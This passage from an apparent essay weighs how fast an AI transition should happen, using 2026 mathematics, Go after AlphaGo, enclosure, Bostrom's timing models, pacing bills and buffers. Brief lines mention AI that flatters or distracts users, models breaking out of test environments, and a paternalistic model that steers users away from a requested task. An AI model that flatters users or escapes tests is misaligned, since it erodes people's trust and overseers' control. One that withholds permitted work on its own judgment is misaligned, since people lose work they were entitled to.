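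Respondents also doubted that anyone would pay thousands of young people to explain machine proofs, particularly since AI may soon explain them better. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, predicted in July that within a few years AI would also propose insightful definitions and conjectures. Klainerman calls this prediction irresponsible because it demoralizes young people and because AI has not shown that it can invent theories. The effect on young people has no bearing on whether Tsimerman is right. AI's unproven ability to invent theories is a fair reason to doubt his prediction, but mathematicians have repeatedly underestimated AI in 2026.

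Thurston's argument explains why people might go on doing mathematics, and it is a good answer to anyone who thinks the subject is finished. But it doesn't restore the feeling that others need your work, which Aaronson and Strogatz miss. Unlike the Crow warriors Lear describes, mathematicians can go on doing what they did before, but they may still find it hard to see the point of proving what an AI could have proved overnight.

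Some people see a different role for mathematicians. Shing-Tung Yau, a Fields medallist who called the Riemann proof a good omen, expects mathematics to become more like physics and chemistry. AI would often find the answer first, and people would then work out the reasons and decide what to study next. *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026) similarly proposes that researchers study AI's mathematical behaviour through experiments, as a physical process. This would leave people with more to discover than digesting proofs does, at least until AI becomes better than them at experiments too.

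Thurston's essay also includes a story that fits 2026 well. Early in his career, he proved so many results about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, that other people left the subject. They told him, as a compliment, that he was killing the field. Thurston came to think he had given people theorems when they wanted ways of thinking. In his next subject he put much more effort into sharing methods and left others plenty to do, and that field grew. How someone releases results can therefore affect whether others stay, even if the results are equally good. But Thurston could decide on his own to hold back, and those who left could move to other areas of mathematics.

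### Asking the companies to stop

Mathematicians were slow to respond as a group. Around 60 people met in Leiden in September 2025 to discuss the mechanization of mathematics, and a working group then spent eight months on a declaration. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) states that it reflects the technology and practice of May 2026, but the technology was very different two months later.

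Mathematicians responded much faster after the Navier–Stokes announcement. Within about a week, 25 Fields medallists published a declaration warning companies against treating unsolved problems as mere benchmarks (Howlett, 2026, *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*). More than 7,200 mathematicians signed it within days. OpenAI then approached several mathematicians about an advisory board, but they set up an independent one instead, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Its nine members are unpaid and have no power over any company's decisions. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) says that apart from confidentiality requirements, they have signed nothing that limits what they may say in public.

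On 29 September, after more than 600 people had sent in comments, the group published its recommendations as AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). It asked companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that other scientists can't use. Knowing that they might refuse, the group also set out how to release any results:

- The company should credit earlier human ideas and have the proofs written up in the normal style of a mathematical paper.
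- It should place them in a repository that no AI company controls, and have a computer check them as far as possible.
- It should publish the prompts, the time taken and the estimated cost, and say how many comparable problems the AI failed to solve.
- It should help to pay for the work of understanding the results, through existing nonprofit organisations and without directing that work.

Of the group's recommendations, only the request to stop testing would have slowed AI research, and it failed. The Riemann proof shows that companies kept working on famous problems. The group also wanted companies to release significant results as soon as possible. Quick release helps students, who can't plan a thesis while a company holds a secret list of solved problems, but it also means that many people's projects lose their value on the same day.

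The request for money was somewhat more successful. In mid-October, the Simons Foundation, a nonprofit that funds science, announced a $15 million programme with OpenAI and Anthropic for workshops, checking AI results and developing standards. The programme resembles what AGMAI had asked for two weeks earlier, although talks about it may well have already begun by then. Critics pointed out that $15 million would pay for only a few dozen two-year postdocs, that most of the money would go to checking AI's output and learning to use the tools, and that the programme would create hardly any permanent jobs.

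### Rules within the profession

Mathematicians and computer scientists can change their own institutions without the companies' agreement. Several did so in the autumn of 2026, mainly to deal with a large increase in papers. On 1 October, arXiv, the server where most mathematicians post their papers, limited each submitter to two a month and called the limit a stopgap. Submissions in all fields still rose from 40,363 in September to 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education. They might have risen further without the limit, but few people ever posted more than two papers a month, so it can do little about a rise caused by many people each posting one or two.

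STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, changed its submission rules for 2027. Each author may submit at most five papers, submissions are public, and every paper needs a video in which an author explains the work. The organisers allow AI but want to know whether authors understand their own results, as the program committee explains in *Explaining the New Policies*. The public list showed 1,665 submissions in November, about twice the usual number, so these rules didn't prevent a surge either. The videos could still help careers if they let committees recognize people who understand their subject.

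Changes to hiring would protect young people more directly. In the blog post *How Will We Judge?*, Lance Fortnow describes a proposal by theoretical computer scientists that hiring committees consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, plus any earlier ones, and test how well the candidate understands them. This would remove much of the pressure to produce papers with AI. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) propose that universities rely more on talks, oral examinations, mentoring and collaborative work. It is too early to know whether either proposal works, because few committees have had time to try them. Both would change the grounds on which jobs are awarded without creating more jobs, so they should reduce the arms race but not the shortage of jobs.

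Members of the Association for Human Mathematics promise not to publish AI-generated work, and can also choose to do their research without AI. This lets them trust that a colleague won't hand their problem to a machine, though it doesn't slow AI. It is a risky choice for young members while hiring committees reward output. A couple in Manus who left the marriage exchanges on their own would have had the same trouble. An AI-free career will probably be possible only if some departments reserve posts for it.

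Free access to AI could reduce inequality between researchers. OpenAI said in November that it would extend free access to up to 200,000 of them, which would spare some students a monthly subscription and speed up the adoption of AI. Klainerman wants an academic consortium to offer powerful tools with enforceable guarantees that nobody can exploit unpublished ideas. That would address one source of distrust, although it wouldn't have stopped the visitor who broke his promise.

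By early December, none of these measures had clearly improved young mathematicians' prospects or mood. However, two months is too short to judge hiring reforms, and nobody had repeated the MIT survey.

If many young people leave the field now, reforms may come too late. In an August talk called "The End of Mathematics," Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto described a worst case in which AI produces so much research that nobody has a reason to support human experts, and their expertise disappears (reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Litt thinks this is unlikely, but he wants mathematicians to act before they know whether it will happen.

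### Go after AlphaGo

Professional Go players had less warning than mathematicians. Many experts thought AI was about ten years from beating a top player when Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol of South Korea 4–1 in March 2016. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie of China, then the world's highest-ranked player, 3–0. DeepMind chose the timing, though the players agreed to the matches. Professionals kept their ranks, leagues, sponsors and prize money, but they were no longer the final authorities on good play.

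Lee retired in November 2019, at 36. He told the Yonhap news agency that even if he became the best player in the world, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated." In a 2024 interview with The New York Times, he said he had stopped enjoying the game. AI may not have been the only reason. Go players tend to peak in their twenties, and Lee had left the Korean players' association in 2016 after a dispute about its fees. Still, his own explanation deserves weight, and it resembles what Duminil-Copin and Strogatz said in 2026.

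Most other professionals kept playing. Ke Jie cried after his defeat but went on to win several more world titles. Players now study with AI programs far stronger than any human teacher. Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, who has dominated the game in the 2020s, is famous for playing the moves that AI would choose.

In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. They used an AI program to estimate how much each move helped or hurt the player's chance of winning. Professionals made significantly better moves after AI overtook them, and more often played previously unrecorded moves. These new moves were better than the new moves of earlier decades.

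Part of this improvement may be memorization. A player can learn an AI program's usual openings without knowing why they work, and because AI also grades the moves, copying it earns a good score. Choi, Kang and colleagues, in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2025), found that the gains were largest among younger players and early in the game, where memorized moves are most useful. Still, Shin and colleagues' result is evidence against the fear that people stop thinking once AI is better. For mathematics, it suggests that people could learn a lot from AI's proofs if they have the time and a reason to study them.

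None of these studies measured how the players felt. Nobody seems to have tracked depression or life satisfaction among Go professionals before and after 2016, and the records leave out children who decided against a career in Go. Competition survived and play improved, but we don't know whether playing Go means as much to professionals as it used to.

### Why Go may have recovered more easily

Go players can still compete with each other after a machine surpasses them, just as people still run races although cars are faster, and each match is a new contest. In mathematics, by contrast, once AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis, no student can become the first to do it. Mathematicians can always invent new questions, but a question takes decades to acquire the history and connections that make people care about the answer.

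Go organisers can also keep AI out of a match by taking away phones and punishing players who cheat. In 2020 the Korean association suspended Kim Eun-ji, then 13, for a year because she had used AI in an online game. In research, no referee watches people work, and a proof is equally correct whether a person or an AI found it. A ban on AI in research would be very hard to enforce, and it would deprive everyone else of useful results.

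Go and mathematics also get their money from different sources and for different reasons. Fans and sponsors pay to see people compete, and a perfect game between two machines would bore most of them. Governments fund mathematical research largely for its results, or at least for the benefits that may eventually follow. One respondent to the MIT survey pointed out that a university could pay $40,000 a year for a postdoc or give a professor $2,000 worth of AI computing. Teaching is the part of a mathematician's job most like Go in this respect, because students and parents may still want a human teacher.

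Yet many professionals also saw Go as a search for the best move, much like research, and some regarded a great game as a work of art that two people made together. AI damaged this side of Go much more than it damaged the competition, and Lee seems to have missed it most. So Go may have recovered mainly as a sport, which would make it a less hopeful precedent for people who love mathematics as a search for truth.

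Mathematicians could develop the parts of their work that depend on a human performer. Vakil and Akshay Venkatesh, who won a Fields Medal in 2018, already describe good mathematics as a kind of storytelling, and STOC's videos and the proposed oral examinations would reward good storytellers. But Venkatesh doesn't want mathematics to become more of a competition. Only a few people could make a living from an audience, too. Go supports several hundred professionals in each of its leading countries, far fewer people than now do mathematics at universities.

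## Proposals to slow or cushion an AI transition

In September 2026, mathematicians asked AI companies to stop testing hard problems. This was a request for pacing, which means deliberately setting how fast a technology develops or spreads. They also asked the companies to help pay for understanding the results. That would be a buffer, an institution that softens the effects of a change without necessarily slowing it.

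Governments, companies and professions can pace three things:

- Capability growth is how fast developers build better systems. Limits on computer chips or on the size of training runs would slow it.
- Release is when a developer makes a finished system available, and to whom.
- Adoption is how fast workplaces, schools and public services come to rely on AI. Employment law, union contracts and rules that require a human decision all affect it.

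AI usually affects wellbeing most directly through its adoption. A bookkeeper loses a job when the employer switches to AI, which may be years after AI could first do the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay on AI systems that help develop their successors, argues that major changes would follow even if capabilities stopped growing now, because the economy is still at an early stage of using today's models. A company of 100 people can increasingly do the work of 1,000. Much of an abrupt transition could therefore still happen after a freeze on capabilities.

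Mathematics is an exception. OpenAI's manuscripts reduced the value of other people's unfinished work on the day they were released, before any university had adopted anything. When someone's standing depends on being first, release matters more than adoption. Capability growth can also affect people before release or adoption, since a student may give up on a career because of what AI will probably be able to do in five years.

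### Polanyi on the rate of change

*The Great Transformation* (1944), by the economic historian Karl Polanyi, makes the classic argument for slowing a change down. His example is enclosure in England, where from the late fifteenth century landlords fenced off open fields and common land, often to graze sheep, because wool paid better than grain. Polanyi accepted that this eventually made the country richer. But sheep need few workers, and families lost their homes and land before the cloth trade had work for them. Tudor and early Stuart governments passed laws against enclosure and fined landlords. Polanyi argued that these efforts were worthwhile because they slowed enclosure, although historians had dismissed them as futile for failing to stop it. He wrote that "the rate of change is often of no less importance than the direction."

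A simple calculation shows why he could be right. Suppose enclosure will displace 1,000 families, and nearby towns can find work for 50 families a year. If landlords finish in 5 years, 200 families lose their land each year and 150 of them find no work. By the end of the fifth year, 750 families are out of work, and the last of them don't find any until year 20. Altogether, the families spend about 7,500 years without work. If landlords displace the same 1,000 families over 20 years instead, the towns can employ each year's 50 families as they arrive, and hardly anyone is out of work for long.

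Historians have since found that Polanyi's example was less dramatic than he thought. J. R. Wordie estimated in 1983 that about 45 percent of England was already enclosed by 1500, only about 2 percent more was enclosed in the sixteenth century, and enclosure was fastest in the seventeenth. Many villages had been losing people since the Black Death, so sheep sometimes grazed land that tenants had already left. The low figure for the sixteenth century could mean that the Tudor laws worked, but enforcement often depended on local magistrates who were landlords themselves. These findings don't refute Polanyi's general argument, but they make the enclosures weak evidence for it.

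The argument also depends on the towns having work to offer. If AI takes the new jobs as well as the old ones, as Mowshowitz expects, a slower transition still ends with everyone out of paid work. Extra time would then help only if people used it to build other sources of income and standing, or if it let older workers reach retirement before their jobs disappeared. A long transition may also leave people living for decades under rules that no longer quite work. Mead thought people in Manus adapted well because they replaced everything at once.

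A pause in AI development can delay the transition without making it more gradual. If developers stop for two years and employers then adopt everything at once, the change is just as abrupt.

Alvin Toffler's bestseller *Future Shock* (1970) made a more psychological case, arguing that people fall ill or lose their bearings when they face "too much change in too short a time." Toffler drew on research that assigned points to life events such as divorce, marriage or a new job. In a study of American sailors, those with more points tended to report more illness later, but the link was weak. Later work suggested that unwelcome events cause most of the harm, so the amount of change may matter less than whether people want it. The Dubai survey also counts against Toffler's argument, since it found no significant link between how much a woman's own life had changed and her mental health.

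### What a year's delay costs

People would also continue to suffer and die during a delay. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares developing AI far beyond human ability to having risky surgery for a fatal illness. About 170,000 people die every day, and such AI might cure most diseases and reverse ageing.

His simplest model considers only people alive today, who would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence. With superintelligence, their death rate would stay at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, and they would live about 1,400 more years. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, launching superintelligence still raises life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below about 97 percent.

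A second model asks how long to wait while researchers make AI safer. The best delay in years is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the chance of catastrophe with an immediate launch, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). If p is 20 percent and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best delay is about eight months. If p is 50 percent, it is about nine years. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom finds it abhorrent to argue for acceleration in present circumstances, because he thinks the race to superintelligence could kill everyone within years. Benign AI poses no such danger by definition, so p is zero and the formula gives no reason to wait.

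Bostrom's model provides no reason to delay AI so that people can adapt, because it has no term for harm from the transition itself. Adding one would change little under his main assumptions. With a 2.5 percent yearly chance of dying and 1,400 years of life to gain, each year of delay reduces the average person's life expectancy by about 34 years. No case in this comparison involved harm close to that scale. If AI makes people live for centuries, delaying it to give people time to adapt is almost certainly a mistake.

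With more ordinary medical progress, the answer is less obvious. In a hypothetical country of 100 million people, 800,000 die each year. Benign AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths and give each person saved ten more years, at a life satisfaction of 7 out of 10. A year's delay pushes back the whole schedule, so the country loses one year of the full benefit. If each year of a person's life counts for as many points as their satisfaction score, and death counts as zero, the loss is 80,000 × 10 × 7, or 5.6 million points.

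If the transition makes 10 million people one point less satisfied for five years, the harm is 50 million points. The delay is worthwhile if it prevents more than 11 percent (5.6/50) of that harm. The assumptions are all invented, and the table shows how much the answer depends on them.

| Assumptions | Cost of a year's delay (million points) | Transition harm (million points) | Share of harm the delay must prevent |
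|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 5.6 | 50 | 11% |
| AI also makes everyone 0.1 points more satisfied through higher incomes | 15.6 | 50 | 31% |
| Only 2 million people suffer in the transition | 5.6 | 10 | 56% |
| AI prevents half of all deaths and adds 20 years to each life saved | 56 | 50 | More than all of it |

The assumed harm is not extreme. By 1991 average life satisfaction in East Germany had fallen by about half a point, and a drop that size in a country of 100 million would total 50 million points in a single year. The last column is the hardest to estimate because nobody knows how much harm a year's delay would prevent. Russian towns where the main firm changed hands more slowly had fewer deaths among men, but we can't infer from this how much an extra year would help. A year's delay might prevent no harm if nobody used it to prepare.

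The example also assumes that the cures and the upheaval have to arrive together, but Denmark could have treated tuberculosis in Greenland without hurrying people out of their villages. Similarly, a government could approve AI-designed drugs quickly and introduce AI into schools and offices slowly. Bostrom accepts that specialized AI might bring medical breakthroughs before full deployment, and that this would justify a longer wait. But he doubts that death rates would fall quickly, because new treatments need trials and then take years to reach most patients. Slow adoption in offices would also reduce the economic growth that has to pay for treatment and buffers.

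Old and young people have different interests in how fast the transition happens. Bostrom points out that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want superintelligence sooner, since they have less time to wait and less to lose. The young can wait longer. Young people also did worst in Greenland, and young mathematicians have more to lose than older ones, while pensioners were among those who gained most in East Germany. A government that added up everyone's gains and losses might choose a fast transition, and most of the harm would then fall on people at the start of their adult lives.

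### Proposals to slow AI

Rivals are the main practical obstacle to slowing AI development. Amodei argues that the method for building powerful AI is so simple that if one company stops, others will build it nearly as fast, and that if every democratic country stopped, authoritarian ones would carry on. He sees no way to enforce an agreement with them. He thinks a slight slowdown is possible, however, if democracies deny their rivals chips and the machines that make them. That would delay those rivals by a few years at most, and democracies could use some of this lead to build AI more carefully. He wants the time for safety, and any extra time for people to adapt would be a side effect.

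In June 2026 his company, Anthropic, went somewhat further and wrote that it would be good to have the option of slowing or briefly pausing the most advanced AI development, so that "societal structures and alignment research" could keep up. Alignment research is work on making AI do what people intend. Anthropic expects it would join a slowdown if other leading developers did so in a way that everyone could verify. That would require several well-funded companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and an agreement on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides. The trust and inspections needed for nuclear missile treaties took decades to build, and training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. Anyone who cheated could take the lead.

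The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes slowing AI development as extremely complex arms control and argues that the race can't slow down. But *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that these workers asked the US government in July to help build a plan for a slowdown.

Of the current proposals discussed here, only Anthropic's explicitly gives society's need for time as a reason. But it would pace the growth of AI capabilities, and Anthropic itself says today's models are enough to cause major changes. Bostrom warns that a pause could even make the later transition faster. If chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, AI may leap ahead when it ends, and people will have missed the chance to get used to weaker systems. He also worries that a short moratorium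 meant to give society time to adjust could become permanent.

Days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, the US government restricted it, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. Lawfare reports that the model was available again on 1 July. This shows that a government can stop a release quickly, but a pause of about three weeks gives almost nobody time to adapt.

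Congress is considering more lasting powers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals, none of which is law. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before each release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, is the most direct attempt at pacing because it would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, whereas AI overtook mathematicians in less than five months.

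*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a statement from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, outlines legislation designed for safety. The sponsors mention public safety, critical infrastructure, national security and models that break out of test environments, but not jobs or time to adapt. If regulators limited capability growth only when a model looked dangerous, they would have no reason to limit benign AI, which would pass every safety test. Such a law would therefore give everyone else less time to adapt as AI developers got better at safety.

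A bill that Anthropic drafted in the autumn would set a higher bar for intervention, letting the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the bill could make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release. Such a threshold is also badly suited to slow social harm. About 50 people a year were dying by suicide in Greenland by the late 1980s, but nobody in 1950 could have shown that a particular reform threatened their lives.

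Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 countries to agree on a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails. People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers must be open about risks, independent experts must be able to check their work, and the public must be able to trust that AI is a force for good. None of these sets a pace for the AI transition, though the first might slow it incidentally, because people can supervise only so much. Anthropic reports that human review of AI-written code has already become a bottleneck at the company.

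Burnham also says elected governments should shape AI's future. This matters because people often did better when they had some control over a change. But he means national governments, and Nunavut's experience suggests that even control by a territorial government may not be enough.

### Slowing adoption instead

None of these plans directly paces adoption, although adoption affects most people's lives more than the other two. Pacing adoption also depends least on rivals. A country can decide to keep human teachers in its schools or require a doctor to approve each treatment, whatever its competitors build.

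Private companies are harder to slow. A law against layoffs would protect existing staff, but a new company that relies on AI has no staff to lay off and could take the older company's customers. Amodei expects startups to do this wherever established companies adopt AI slowly, so he thinks slow adoption will only delay the transition. He would like AI companies to steer customers towards doing more work with the same staff rather than the same work with fewer, but admits that the market will eventually bring both.

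Public services face less of this problem, so governments could start there. Local control would be easier too. If each town chose when its schools and clinics adopted AI, some would go early and others could learn from them. Communities have run such changes themselves, as with the house openings at Edward River and the band-run schools in British Columbia. But poor places could wait longest and miss the benefits, as East Greenland did.

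### Buffers

Amodei hopes companies will move staff to other work at first. Later, if AI makes the companies rich enough, they might keep paying people who no longer produce anything of economic value. Anthropic is considering such options for its own employees. Dockworkers on the American west coast set a precedent in 1960, when their main union accepted new machinery in return for an employer-paid fund that financed early retirement and protected registered workers from layoffs. Continued pay also slows adoption a little, since a company saves less by replacing people it still has to pay.

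The Gulf monarchies give some support to the idea of continued pay, because citizens with secure salaries and light duties seem to live reasonably well. Russia's company towns, where the firm provided the welfare system, are a warning against relying on employers. Continued pay also would not help people who have not yet been hired, just as a scheme for former hunters would not have covered the bison nations' children.

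Taxes and transfers can reach everyone. Amodei favours progressive taxation, either general or aimed at AI companies. The best evidence for transfers comes from East Germany, where western benefits arrived before most of the job losses, and South Korea's basic pension adds a little more evidence. However, East Germans received transfers from a country that regarded them as fellow citizens. Amodei worries that AI wealth will concentrate around Silicon Valley, and an American tax on it would not help a call-centre worker in Manila unless Americans chose to share the proceeds. Transfers also did little to prevent the resentment that many East Germans still feel.

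Polanyi thought one famous transfer had done great harm. In 1795 magistrates at Speenhamland, in southern England, began topping up low wages from local taxes according to the price of bread. Polanyi argued that employers paid less because the parish made up the difference, and that labourers lost their self-respect. The sociologists Fred Block and Margaret Somers replied in 2003 that he had trusted a biased government report of 1834, and that falling farm prices after the Napoleonic Wars explain the poverty better. Even if Polanyi was right, the problem came from tying the payment to low wages. A payment that everyone gets whatever they earn gives employers much less room to cut pay. Most people in the recent cash trials also kept working much as before.

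Job guarantees can provide the benefits of work that money doesn't, and the trials near Marienthal and among Rohingya refugees support them, though both were small. A guarantee should work well early in a transition, when people can still do useful work such as restoring parks and keeping old people company. Making it work gets harder as AI and robots improve, because participants may realize that a machine could do their job better. The Gulf's undemanding public jobs are a doubtful model for that stage, because citizens there have higher status than foreign workers.

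The most recent proposals use AI itself to cushion the transition. Amodei wants models to have their users' long-term interests at heart, in a way that thoughtful people would endorse. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) propose a research programme for this in *Positive Alignment*. They argue that AI developers have concentrated on preventing harm, much as psychology once concentrated on illness, and that a system can follow every rule and still flatter or distract people. They want developers to train models to help people flourish, including in their health, sense of meaning, character and close relationships, and to test whether the models do so.

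Some need to cushion the transition is already visible inside Anthropic, even among employees with well-paid jobs and AI that does what they ask. One employee said work had run on "a gift economy of small favors," such as asking a colleague for help with a script. Asking Claude is faster and leaves no favor to return, but each request is a missed chance to work with another person. Another employee said that when everything goes well, it is hard not to feel that "nothing I do matters." A model designed for employees' long-term interests might sometimes suggest that they ask a colleague, or help them learn a skill instead of doing the task.

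No past community had a buffer like this, so the historical evidence is indirect. Danish officials in Greenland also believed they were acting in people's long-term interests when they sent children away to become a Danish-speaking elite. Laukkonen and colleagues recognize the danger of paternalism. They want users and communities to choose the goals an AI helps them pursue, and would let people opt for a system that simply follows instructions. The lower suicide rates among self-governing First Nations give modest support to community control. But people who can switch off the helpful version may do so just when it becomes inconvenient, and companies that earn more from heavier AI use have little reason to discourage this. A town or school that chose the settings for shared systems could better resist that pressure, though some members would live with choices they had voted against.
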